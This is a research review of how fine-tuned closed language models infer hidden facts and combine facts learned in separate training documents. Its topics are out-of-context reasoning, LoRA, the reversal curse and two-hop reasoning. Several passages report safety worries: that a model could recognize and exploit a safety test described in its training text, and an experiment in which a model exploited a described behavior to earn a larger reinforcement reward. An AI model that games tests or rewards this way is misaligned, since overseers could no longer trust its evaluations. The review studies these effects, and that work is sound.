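# Inferring latent representations from how closed models generalize after fine-tuning

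## Fine-tuning access to closed models and what is inferred from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models over the internet but keep the models on their own machines. These models are called closed because only the provider can see their internal numbers. Anyone can download an open model and inspect its internal numbers.

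Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an API. Customers submit examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and customers can then query the copy. Researchers use this service to train a copy on a narrow set of examples, find that it behaves in new ways on questions the training didn't cover, and infer from this behavior what the model must represent internally. It is unclear how much such reasoning can establish, because nobody outside the company can check the inferences against the model's internals.

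The numbers inside a model are its weights and its activations. Training determines the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next. The network computes the activations layer by layer from the weights and a particular input, so they change with each input. During training, a program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Providers first do this on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

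### One training job

A fine-tuning job starts with a text file, according to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Each line is one example, pairing a user's message with the reply the customer wants. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50; research experiments often use thousands. The customer uploads the file, names a base model and picks a training method. Supervised fine-tuning, the default, makes the supplied replies more probable. OpenAI has also offered preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement training, in which a grader scores the model's own answers.

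The customer can then set only a few options: the number of epochs (passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples are used for each adjustment of the weights), a learning-rate multiplier that scales the size of each adjustment, and a seed that fixes the run's random choices. In OpenAI's worked example, GPT-4.1 nano trains for ten epochs with a batch size of one, and the job takes about fifteen minutes.

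After fine-tuning, the customer receives a model name to use in requests in place of the base model's name, and the fine-tuned copy answers them. OpenAI also reports some statistics, such as the share of tokens in the example replies that the model predicts correctly, and keeps a usable copy of the model from the end of each of the last three epochs. A researcher can compare these copies to see whether a behavior was still increasing when training stopped, but after a long training run no copies remain from the early epochs, when the behavior first appeared.

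OpenAI does not give customers the model's weights, from before or after fine-tuning, or its activations. Customers also cannot search the pretraining text to check whether it already contained a supposedly new fact. The guide does not specify which algorithm adjusts the weights or which layers it adjusts. Experiments on open models suggest that this choice can change what a model learns.

Settings of this sort can decide a result. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained two closed OpenAI models and a small open one, Llama 3.2 1B, to answer in a conversational tone. They could set the open model's learning rate directly. In one configuration, training on 9,000 examples at a rate of 0.0001 produced the target style in only 46.1% of answers, while the same examples at 0.001 produced it in 96.4%. For OpenAI's models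 they could set only the learning rate multiplier, and they found no explanation of it in the documentation. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, explains in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that the multiplier there applies to the learning rate used in the original pretraining, but customers do not get that number. So when a closed model fails to learn something from its training examples, the reason may be a setting that the researcher cannot see, which makes a failure much harder to interpret than a success.

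Researchers commonly assume that providers do not adjust all of a model's weights but use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces the usual multiplication by a weight matrix with

$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

where x is the list of activations that enters the matrix and h the list that leaves it. The original weights W stay frozen. Training changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together contain about 131,000, which is less than 1% of that. The constant α scales the addition, and B usually starts as all zeros, so that the model begins training with its old behavior intact. The attraction for a provider is obvious: one copy of W can serve every customer, with a small A and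 B for each.

LoRA also matters for the inference from behavior to internals. For any input x, the added term (α/r)BAx is a linear combination of r fixed directions. Someone who knew the rank and the adapted layers would therefore know something about the form of what training had added at those layers before running any experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows these details for its service. Marquardt and Brule "assume" that OpenAI uses LoRA, note that the documentation does not explain the implementation in any detail, and list the rank of their OpenAI runs as unknown. Microsoft states that it uses LoRA but does not name the rank or the layers. Its description of LoRA as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one is loose, since W stays the same and only the change added to it has low rank.

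### From behavior to representation

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on many short texts, one of which mentions that Marta Oduya, an invented novelist, was born in the year after the first moon landing. In a new conversation, the researcher asks how old Oduya turned in 1990. If the model reliably answers "twenty", it is doing out-of-context reasoning, which means using information learned in training, and absent from the prompt, to answer a new question. If the prompt had included the sentence about Oduya's birth, the same answer would be ordinary reading comprehension.

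In a harder version, no training example states the fact, but the examples depend on it. For instance, a model trained on distances to an unnamed city can later identify the city. The hidden fact or rule that determines the examples is called a latent.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that later computation uses. If we say that the model now represents the birth year or the city, we are therefore making two claims, which researchers test in different ways.

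With an open model, researchers usually test for the information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. If the probe can predict Oduya's birth year, the year can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. The activations of the earliest layers derive almost directly from the text of the prompt, so a flexible enough probe could extract nearly anything about the prompt from them, including plenty that has no influence on the answer. To show that the model uses the year, a researcher has to overwrite the activations with ones that carry a different year, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes to match.

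Neither test is possible on a closed model, where the evidence must come from the model's outputs. If its answers vary correctly with a fact that only the training examples supplied, then something inside the model must carry that fact through to the output. Such behavior shows that the network uses the information, whereas a probe can find information that the network ignores. But it reveals almost nothing about where or in what form the network represents that information.

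How well the behavior supports a conclusion therefore depends on how much the conclusion asserts. In an invented example, a researcher writes 2,000 customer-service replies for an imaginary hardware shop. The shop refunds purchases up to 45 days old and refuses older ones, but no reply mentions a limit. After fine-tuning on these replies, the model gives 45 days when asked for the shop's limit, writes a refund program that checks whether the purchase is at most 45 days old, and tells a customer on day 50 that it is too late for a refund.

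The most modest conclusion, the information claim, is that the model has learned the limit and can use it in new tasks. Behavior can support this claim well if the model does not give the answer before training and a second copy, trained on replies that follow a 60-day limit, answers 60. The first condition is a reason to choose a limit of 45 days rather than 30, which many models would give for any shop.

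The shared-cause claim is that one internal variable produces the stated number, the program and the advice. This is stronger than the information claim and does not follow from it. Training could have taught the model to associate the shop with the number 45, which comes up in borderline cases, and separately to turn away people with old receipts. The agreement between the three answers is some evidence for a single variable, but less than it seems, because the model would have learned both things from the same replies, so they would tend to agree anyway.

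The form-and-location claim might be that the limit corresponds to a direction in the activations of layer 20, so that adding a multiple of one fixed vector at that layer makes the model more generous with refunds. The three answers are not evidence for or against this, because a network that represented the limit in another layer, or across many layers, could return exactly the same text. Testing the claim requires examining the activations, and only the provider can do that on a closed model.

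### Who can still run these experiments

OpenAI is withdrawing the fine-tuning service that much of this research has relied on. According to its *Deprecations* schedule, OpenAI closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their choice of models had already narrowed by June 2026, when OpenAI listed only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning.

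OpenAI is also shutting down existing fine-tuned models, because it runs a fine-tuned model only as long as it runs the base model. It scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on October 23, 2026. In a notice of October 14, it set January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all models that customers had fine-tuned from them. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the last permitted day will be available for about a week.

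Microsoft's service lasts longer for existing customers. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and gave new customers until March 31 to sign up. For GPT-4.1, the schedule Microsoft had published by June let new customers train only until the base model's retirement on October 14, 2026. These dates can change, as when Microsoft moved the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o from March to October 2027 between February and June.

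| Base model | Shutdown of fine-tuned versions at OpenAI | Earliest end of training at Microsoft, existing customers | Shutdown of fine-tuned versions at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 | not on the schedule | not on the schedule |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
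| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |

Microsoft also lists GPT-5 for fine-tuning, but access is restricted and the only method is reinforcement learning. This method doesn't suit most of these experiments, because the customer supplies a way of scoring answers rather than example replies that could contain a hidden value. Google has sold fine-tuning of some Gemini models, and Amazon has sold fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Researchers could use either service for a new experiment of the same design, but not to rerun one done on GPT-4o.

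Outside researchers will therefore soon be unable to replicate these experiments exactly, because that requires the same base model and training procedure, and no customer can start a fine-tuning job at OpenAI after January 6. Losing the finished models is arguably worse. For now, a critic who thinks a published experiment lacked a control can ask the researchers to put more questions to the fine-tuned model. Once OpenAI shuts that model down, critics can check only the training files, prompts and answers that the researchers saved. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which may suit a business but doesn't help someone who needs the old weights.

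A rerun at Microsoft would start from the same named version of the model but might use a different training procedure, because OpenAI has not documented its own. If the effect did not appear, that difference could be one of several reasons. Running the old training files on an open model is the more durable option and has the large advantage of letting the researcher examine the activations. However, it tests whether models in general show the effect, not whether GPT-4o did. If a small open model shows no effect, that may only mean it is less capable than the closed one.

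## Inferring a hidden value from scattered training examples

Most research on hidden values builds on *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API on examples that depended on a fact without stating it, then asked the models about the fact. They were worried that if a developer deleted a dangerous fact from the training text, a model might still work it out from the many remaining documents that depended on it.

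Each of their tasks has a hidden value z. One function of z produces the training documents and another produces the test questions:

$$d_1,\dots,d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions Q without including any of the documents in the prompt or letting it write out intermediate reasoning. The questions differ in form from the documents. If z is the fact that "City 50337" means Paris, a document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney, and a question might ask which country City 50337 is in. The documents and questions should have nothing useful in common except z, so that a model can answer well only if it has learned z. Real tasks don't fully meet this condition, and most of the study's controls address ways they fall short.

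### A city known only by its distances

In the Locations task, the hidden values are the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training example gives the distance or compass direction between a known city and one of these five, which is identified only by a code. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own random codes, on 25,225 examples per copy (about 5,000 per hidden city).

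When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. They were also asked to pick a common food in the coded city from five options, with the four wrong ones taken from countries in the same region. The models put 57% of their probability on the right dish. This question takes an extra step, because the model has to get from the code to a country and then to that country's food.

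The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from City 50337, because a model could have guessed the answer from a single training example that placed it twenty kilometers from Versailles. They also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km and rounded it, so that the model couldn't match a figure it remembered from pretraining.

Another worry is that GPT-3.5 may tend to answer "Paris" whatever the question. To measure this, the researchers kept Paris as the target and asked about randomly chosen codes. A model that always named one of the five cities but ignored the code would average 20% on this baseline. For multiple-choice questions, they compared against the model before fine-tuning. They chose the options carefully because models tend to pick the country in the middle of the others. For a question about France, for example, they listed the countries around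 Belgium.

Two features of the design made the task easier. Every training and test prompt opened with the information that a GPS company had assigned codes to real cities, so the models only had to infer which city was meant. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When they tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town.

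The models may also have learned rough coordinates for City 50337 rather than that it is Paris. Rough coordinates would predict the distances just as well, and the model could work out the nearest famous city only when asked for a name. The Ankara result fits both accounts. Someone could distinguish them by checking whether the distances such a model predicts center on Ankara or on Istanbul, about 350 km away.

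### Functions with meaningless names

The Functions task has a larger space of possible hidden values. Each training example is a short Python program that imports a function under a random six-letter name, applies it to a whole number and prints the result. Treutlein and colleagues used 19 functions, such as x + 14, 3x + 2 and the remainder of x after division by 2. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples. About half of these applied one function to one number, or roughly 13 for each pairing of function and input.

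None of the training examples included a question about what a function does, but the models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simpler functions. They could also find an input that would produce a given output. This is slightly surprising because earlier studies found that models trained on statements in one direction often can't reverse them. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 could already invert simple functions and only had to learn which function the name stood for. The control was again to swap the names, and a model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would score 1 in 19.

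The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but x + 5 almost never. For x + 5 they often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, as if they had learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. They also struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When a function's name began with "py", they sometimes printed the text Python uses to describe a function object.

The models did worst at combining functions. For eight of the functions, half of the training examples showed how to apply one function to the result of another, or how to add and subtract their outputs. The researchers then tested the same operations on functions that the models had seen only alone. The models beat the baseline by 6% on composition and by 20% on addition and subtraction. These were the only test questions whose form also appeared in training, because they were too hard for the models otherwise.

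The researchers repeated the experiment with constants between −1,000 and 1,000, because GPT-3.5 may have seen x − 1 and its typical outputs so often in pretraining that a few examples were enough for it to recall the function. The models could still define and invert functions such as x + 883, so familiarity can't explain much of their success.

In all of these experiments the hidden value has a name, which signals that there is something to learn and may give the model something convenient to associate the answer with. In the Mixture of Functions task, the hidden value has no name. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers picked two functions out of five. Each of the 6,000 training documents shows three inputs and their outputs for one of the two functions, with a vague instruction such as "Compute the output for the given input." The hidden value is the pair of functions, which no single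 document can reveal because each document uses only one.

Twenty copies of GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. The researchers then asked them which functions the task could have used, and counted an answer as correct only if it named both functions and no others. Accuracy was poor, though above the baseline. The fine-tuned models were also better than the original model at stating that there were two functions, and they could give the largest or smallest possible output for a given input.

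So a name isn't strictly necessary. But before each question, the researchers inserted a prompt in the style of the training documents, with the answers redacted, because this improved the results. The models may have relied on this familiar format in place of a name, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Coins, and how many flips it takes

In the Coins task, the hidden value is a probability. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4 on flips of four imaginary coins with names like KLS. Two coins are fair, one favors heads, and one favors tails by the same amount. The biased coins land on their favored side with probability 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. Each training example reports one flip as the output of one of 15 small programs, and there are 1,500 examples for each coin.

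A single flip says very little about whether a coin has a bias of 0.7 or 0.8. The best method is to count the heads in n flips and guess 0.8 if the count reaches some cut-off. A coin with bias p gives np heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). For n = 122, that means 85.4 heads with a standard deviation of 5.1 if the bias is 0.7, and 97.6 with a standard deviation of 4.4 if it is 0.8. A cut-off of 92 heads lies about 1.3 standard deviations from either average, and roughly 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. In general, the number of flips needed is about

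$$n \approx \left(\frac{k\left(\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}+\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}\right)}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2$$

where k is the number of standard deviations that matches the error one will accept. For 90% confidence k is 1.28 and the formula gives 121. The researchers' exact calculation gives 122, and 200 for 95% confidence. (It assumes independent flips, whereas the training file contained the two outcomes in fixed proportions, so the figures are only a guide.)

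The researchers asked each model whether a coin was more likely to have landed on its favored side 70 or 80 times out of 100. Every model preferred 80, but those trained on a bias of 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on from the strength of this preference alone for 22 of the 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

Guessing would sort 22 or more of 24 models correctly about once in 56,000 attempts, and less than once in 7,000 even if someone picked the cut-off after seeing the answers, so luck is a poor explanation for this result. The minimum of 122 flips also applies to any method of guessing the bias from the data, including reading the guess off a model's answer. Sorting models with 92% accuracy therefore suggests that each answer depends on more than a hundred training examples. With so few models, though, the true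 accuracy could be as low as 73%, which would take only about 30 flips, still far more than any one document contains.

A model trained on a bias of 0.7 gives the wrong answer, and only someone who compares many models can recover the bias. On ordinary questions about the coins, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline when it needed only the direction of the bias, such as when choosing a coin to bet on heads, but it couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well at both.

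The models' predictions of single flips were also too extreme. The researchers report an average predicted probability of 0.97 for coins with a true bias of 0.8, and 0.82 for coins with a true bias of 0.7. They don't know why, but they suspect either the earlier training that turned these models into chat assistants or some undocumented step in OpenAI's fine-tuning. They couldn't check either explanation because the models are closed.

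### Values that follow only from many equations

The fifth task, Parity Learning, has eight variables with random names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each training example gives the parity (odd or even) of the sum of four, five or six variables. If A + B + C + D is odd, A could still be 0 or 1, because B + C + D could be odd or even. A model can generally infer the values only by combining many examples. Theorists use parity as a standard example of a hard learning problem.

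The version in the study is a little easier than that, because a program may include the same variable twice. In A + A + B + B + C, the first four terms always add up to an even number, so the answer depends only on C. When variables are drawn at random, the answer depends on a single variable in about 6% of the examples. No example prints a variable's value by itself, but a model that had learned to cancel repeats could work out some values from individual examples.

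After 32,000 examples, the GPT-3.5 models in the study by Treutlein and colleagues assigned 80% probability to a variable's correct value when asked for it directly, in Python or in English. They could also use the variables in programs that divided a variable by 3, inserted it into text or printed one of two words depending on its value. For several of these questions, the researchers first had to show the model solved examples with other variables, because after so much training on answers of 0 and 1, the models had trouble producing anything else.

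The researchers repeated this task on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, an open model, using LoRA and twelve times as many examples. Both beat the baseline, so the effect does not depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's service, at least for this task.

### When the model works out the value

A fine-tuned model can answer every question about City 50337 correctly without having inferred during training that the city is Paris. It could have memorized many distances, then recall some of them when asked a question and work out the city from those. The answers would look the same, but the weights would store only the distances, not the fact that the city is Paris.

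To test whether a fine-tuned model could infer the hidden value by recalling its training examples when questioned, Treutlein and colleagues tried in-context learning. They put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been fine-tuned and asked it the same questions. The model failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On Functions and Mixture of Functions it beat the baselines but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. They argue that if GPT-3.5 can't infer the hidden value with the examples in front of it, it is unlikely to do so from examples it has to recall, so the fine-tuned models probably learned the value during fine-tuning.

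The comparison looks uneven because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. The researchers respond that the prompting results hardly improved between 10 and 200 examples. That is weak evidence about how prompts with 5,000 examples would do, but their own numbers support a better argument. By their calculation, 200 flips are enough to distinguish a coin bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 95% confidence. About a dozen parity equations will usually determine eight variables, and a handful of rough distances is enough to place a city on a map. The prompts therefore contained the information, and GPT-3.5 failed to extract or use it.

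Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) that open models can encode new meanings defined in a prompt and still struggle to apply them. Similarly, in *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model that saw a few points of an unknown function could fill in further points along a straight or steadily rising line and still describe the pattern wrongly. GPT-3.5 may therefore have inferred more from its 200 examples than its answers suggest.

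That gives little support to the memorized-distances account, though, because a model that recalls distances must also infer the city and use it before it answers, so it would have the same difficulty. And in Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 couldn't do the training task from examples in the prompt, so putting a value into words wasn't its only problem there.

The argument assumes that recalled examples are no easier to combine than written ones, which the comparison cannot test. It also applies mainly to GPT-3.5. In preliminary tests, Treutlein and colleagues got better in-context results from GPT-4 on all tasks. GPT-4o also improved on GPT-3.5 in Locations, though it still did worse than fine-tuning. Newer models can do more in a single step, and tests by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, show that recent ones can chain two or three facts without writing anything down. GPT-3.5's failure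 therefore doesn't rule out that those models infer the value when they are asked the question.

So the comparison makes it likely that GPT-3.5 had done most of the inference by the end of training. It doesn't show whether the model had inferred "Paris" by then or only an intermediate result, such as rough coordinates. Owain Evans, who managed the project, writes in his primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), that in certain cases some aspect of the reasoning "could be said to take place" during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

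### Larger and newer models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues ran on both models; they left out Functions to save money. On Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage on the other questions can't come from having learned the training examples better. The researchers caution that this may not mean larger models are better at this kind of inference, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

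Results for open models are less consistent. On Parity Learning, the smaller Llama 3 was better at stating the variables' values, and the larger one was better at using them in text and in choices between words. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued the pretraining of open models on invented facts that followed a taxonomy, and measured how well the models generalized along it. With identical data, larger models generalized less, both among Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and among OLMo 2 models of 1 to 7 billion. These models are all small, and generalizing along a taxonomy is a different task from inferring a hidden city, so this doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result. But two closed models are weak evidence for a claim about scale.

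Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, reran Locations and Functions on a newer model, Google's open Gemma 3 12B. When they applied LoRA to all layers, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. When they applied it to one suitable layer, the model did well on a function from the original study, 3x + 2, and had some success on Locations. They think using a single layer probably helps by keeping the model from overfitting. Whether the effect appears can therefore depend on which layers are fine-tuned, and OpenAI does not disclose this for its own service.

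*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a newer closed model, has a related ability to identify a fictitious chatbot from examples of its replies. In that study, however, the earlier training had explicitly described the chatbot's behavior.

### Which claims the results support

The information claim, that a model has learned the hidden value and can use it in new tasks, is well supported for several of these tasks. The names were random, the answers changed with the name, and the training examples contained no answers to the test questions. The exceptions are failures in particular cases, such as x + 5, and results that beat the baseline but were still not good, such as those for Mixture of Functions.

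These tasks offer better evidence for the shared-cause claim, that one internal variable produces the different answers, than a model that repeats several things it saw together in training. A model can't learn a separate association between City 50337 and boeuf bourguignon from distances to hundreds of cities, so whatever links the code to French food must depend on what the model learned from those distances. That link could still be something vaguer than Paris, such as a region, with another learned cue helping the model pick the city's name.

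Some results also fit poorly with the idea that the models learn a single variable that every task can use. In Locations, the models predicted distances less accurately for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, probably because training had taught them to answer with large numbers. In Functions, they could barely compose functions, although GPT-3.5 did better with examples in the prompt. Functions learned through fine-tuning were apparently harder to combine than functions learned from the prompt.

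The coin experiments provided, almost by accident, the most direct test of whether one internal number produced both the models' predictions and their reports. The models predicted flips as if a 0.7 coin had a bias of 0.82, so a model that reports 0.8 for that coin may be describing its own predictions accurately. If one number produced both, the reports should match the learned probabilities better than the true ones. Treutlein and colleagues rescored the answers against the learned probabilities. The multiple-choice scores did not change, but when the models had to write down the probability themselves, GPT-4's scores rose and GPT-3.5's fell. The researchers call this inconclusive.

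| Task | Support for the information claim | Support for the shared-cause claim |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | strong for famous cities | moderate: city, country and food all follow from distances |
| Functions | strong for most simple functions | mixed: inversion works, composition barely does |
| Mixture of Functions | weak | very little |
| Coins | good for the direction of the bias, weak for its size | inconclusive when tested |
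| Parity Learning | strong | moderate: the values work in several kinds of program |

A sharper test would check whether a model's mistakes match across types of question. A model that wrongly takes City 50337 for London should also choose British food if it uses a single variable for the city's identity, but not necessarily if it learned separate associations. Average scores for each type of question can't show whether the errors match, but anyone with the individual answers could check.

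None of the five tasks supports a claim about what form the hidden value takes inside the model or where it is stored, and Treutlein and colleagues do not make one. They list their lack of access to the architecture and the fine-tuning algorithm as a limitation and suggest that later work examine how models learn and represent hidden values internally.

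## Combining facts taught in separate documents

Treutlein and colleagues trained models on distances to City 50337 without stating in any example which city it was. In other experiments, researchers state the facts outright in the training data, then test whether a model can act on a fact, or combine two, when the prompt doesn't repeat them. Models often fail these tests, and researchers have treated the failures as evidence about how models store facts.

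### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 and Meta's open LLaMA-1 could imitate chatbots that their training data only described. They worried that a model might learn about a safety test from its training text and later recognize and exploit it. They invented seven chatbots with one habit each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The training documents describe these habits but contain no examples of them. At test time, the prompt names a chatbot and asks it a question, and the model has to reply as that chatbot would.

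The researchers first trained GPT-3 on one sentence describing each chatbot, repeated 300 times. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, the score rose to 17%. Adding example replies from three other chatbots helped further, but had no effect without the rewordings.

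An average of 17% over seven chatbots is still low, since a model that imitated one of them perfectly and ignored the rest would score 14%. Even the smallest models had learned the descriptions well enough to recall them when the researchers asked in a new way, so recalling a fact was much easier than acting on it. The tasks themselves were part of the difficulty, because smaller models did badly on them even with the description in the prompt.

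In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and separate training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The best model scored 9%. But with one prompt, GPT-3 answered most of the Pangolin questions in German. This is hard to explain unless it combined the two facts.

Even a weak tendency of this kind can matter if later training rewards it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to write movie reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive review and 10 for writing in German. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German. Copies whose earlier training included the documents about Pangolin were writing 88% of their reviews in German after 500 reinforcement learning steps. Copies trained on the same documents minus those about Pangolin never received the larger reward.

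Imran and colleagues tested the opposite inference, from a behavior to the chatbot that shows it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on question-and-answer pairs (300 after rewording) that described two chatbots. Pangolin is a version of Albatross that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl is a new chatbot that uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which the replies attributed to it followed one of these habits, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaved.

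GPT-4o could identify only one of the three chatbots from its replies. After one or more replies in German, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, though it already did so 49% of the time with no replies. After replies full of vowel words, it named Axolotl less often than before. GPT-4o mini could not identify any of the three.

It's also unclear whether GPT-4o inferred the habit from the German replies and then the name from the habit, or had only learned to associate German with the word "Pangolin". Imran and colleagues suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, since that association alone couldn't supply the answer, but they did not run this test.

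In their second experiment, they trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of vowel words. A copy already trained on the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while a copy without that training took all seven. This difference does not establish that the first copy had recognized Axolotl, because it called itself Axolotl less and less often after the second round, and by the sixth less often than before the rounds began. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting its earlier training. The comparison copy had also received no earlier fine-tuning at all, so a fairer control would have been trained on descriptions of an unrelated chatbot first.

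### The reversal curse

During the chatbot study, two of the researchers noticed a failure that led to a separate paper, *The Reversal Curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's API on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The name came first in 30 of the facts, and the description came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

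After training on sentences that put the description before the name, GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When questions reversed the training order, its accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

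A model that scores zero could still have partial knowledge, so the researchers also checked the probabilities. For facts it had seen with the name first, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training file. Larger models, more data and extra facts stated in both orders did not help. Yet models easily reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt.

The effect may also extend to facts learned in pretraining. When GPT-4 was asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, the researchers counted 79% of its answers as correct. When they asked for the child of those parents, it succeeded 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text, and because the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already produced in the other direction.

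The natural interpretation is that the model stores the fact as a one-way lookup from the first item to the second. Berglund and colleagues sketch how training could cause this. A training step that makes "B" more likely after "A" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but it doesn't reward the model for adding information about A to its representation of B. They also cite studies of open models in which editing a fact in one direction left the reverse direction unchanged.

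Neural networks don't always fail to reverse facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. The failure is therefore evidence about how next-token training stores facts, but much weaker evidence about what a network could represent.

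### Joining two new facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, which the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They gave the models practice by including such questions and their answers in training for 450 pairs of facts, and tested the models on another 243 pairs.

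All four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) learned the individual facts. They did well on the combined questions if they could first write that Russ is married to Hay, but scored at chance without that step. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of the correct answer, and it was no higher than that of an answer taken from a different question.

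The study first circulated as *The Two-Hop Curse*, a title that suggested a general limit. The researchers are more careful in the revised version, because Llama 3 had some success at combining two facts when they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one it knew from pretraining. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, likes Scala best of all programming languages, it could sometimes name the creator of her favorite language. Across 17 sets of facts like this, Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered roughly 20% of the combined questions. If a model needs both facts to answer, Llama could have answered at most about 65% of the questions, and it answered around three in ten of those.

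Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle item causes the problem. Learning whom Russ married trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to start from "Hay" as an input. The internal state that produces the word may not work as the starting point for the next lookup. They are still surprised that the model can combine a new fact with an old one, and they don't explain why it can. Perhaps "Scala" had appeared in both roles many times during pretraining, so the two roles were already connected, while the model had to learn Hay from scratch during fine-tuning.

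The successful experiment used only Llama. GPT-4o failed with two new facts, and the study does not show whether it would also have succeeded with one new fact and one old one.

### From a failure to how the model stores the fact

A model may give the wrong birthplace for Russ's spouse because it never learned one of the facts. It may instead have stored a fact in layers where it can't use that fact to answer this question. Or the question may not trigger the lookup, although a different wording would.

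Asking for each fact directly is an easy way to check whether the model learned it. The two-hop models passed this check, and so did GPT-3 in the reversal study, at least for facts with the description first. GPT-3's weights therefore contained the information in those facts, but the reversed questions didn't retrieve it.

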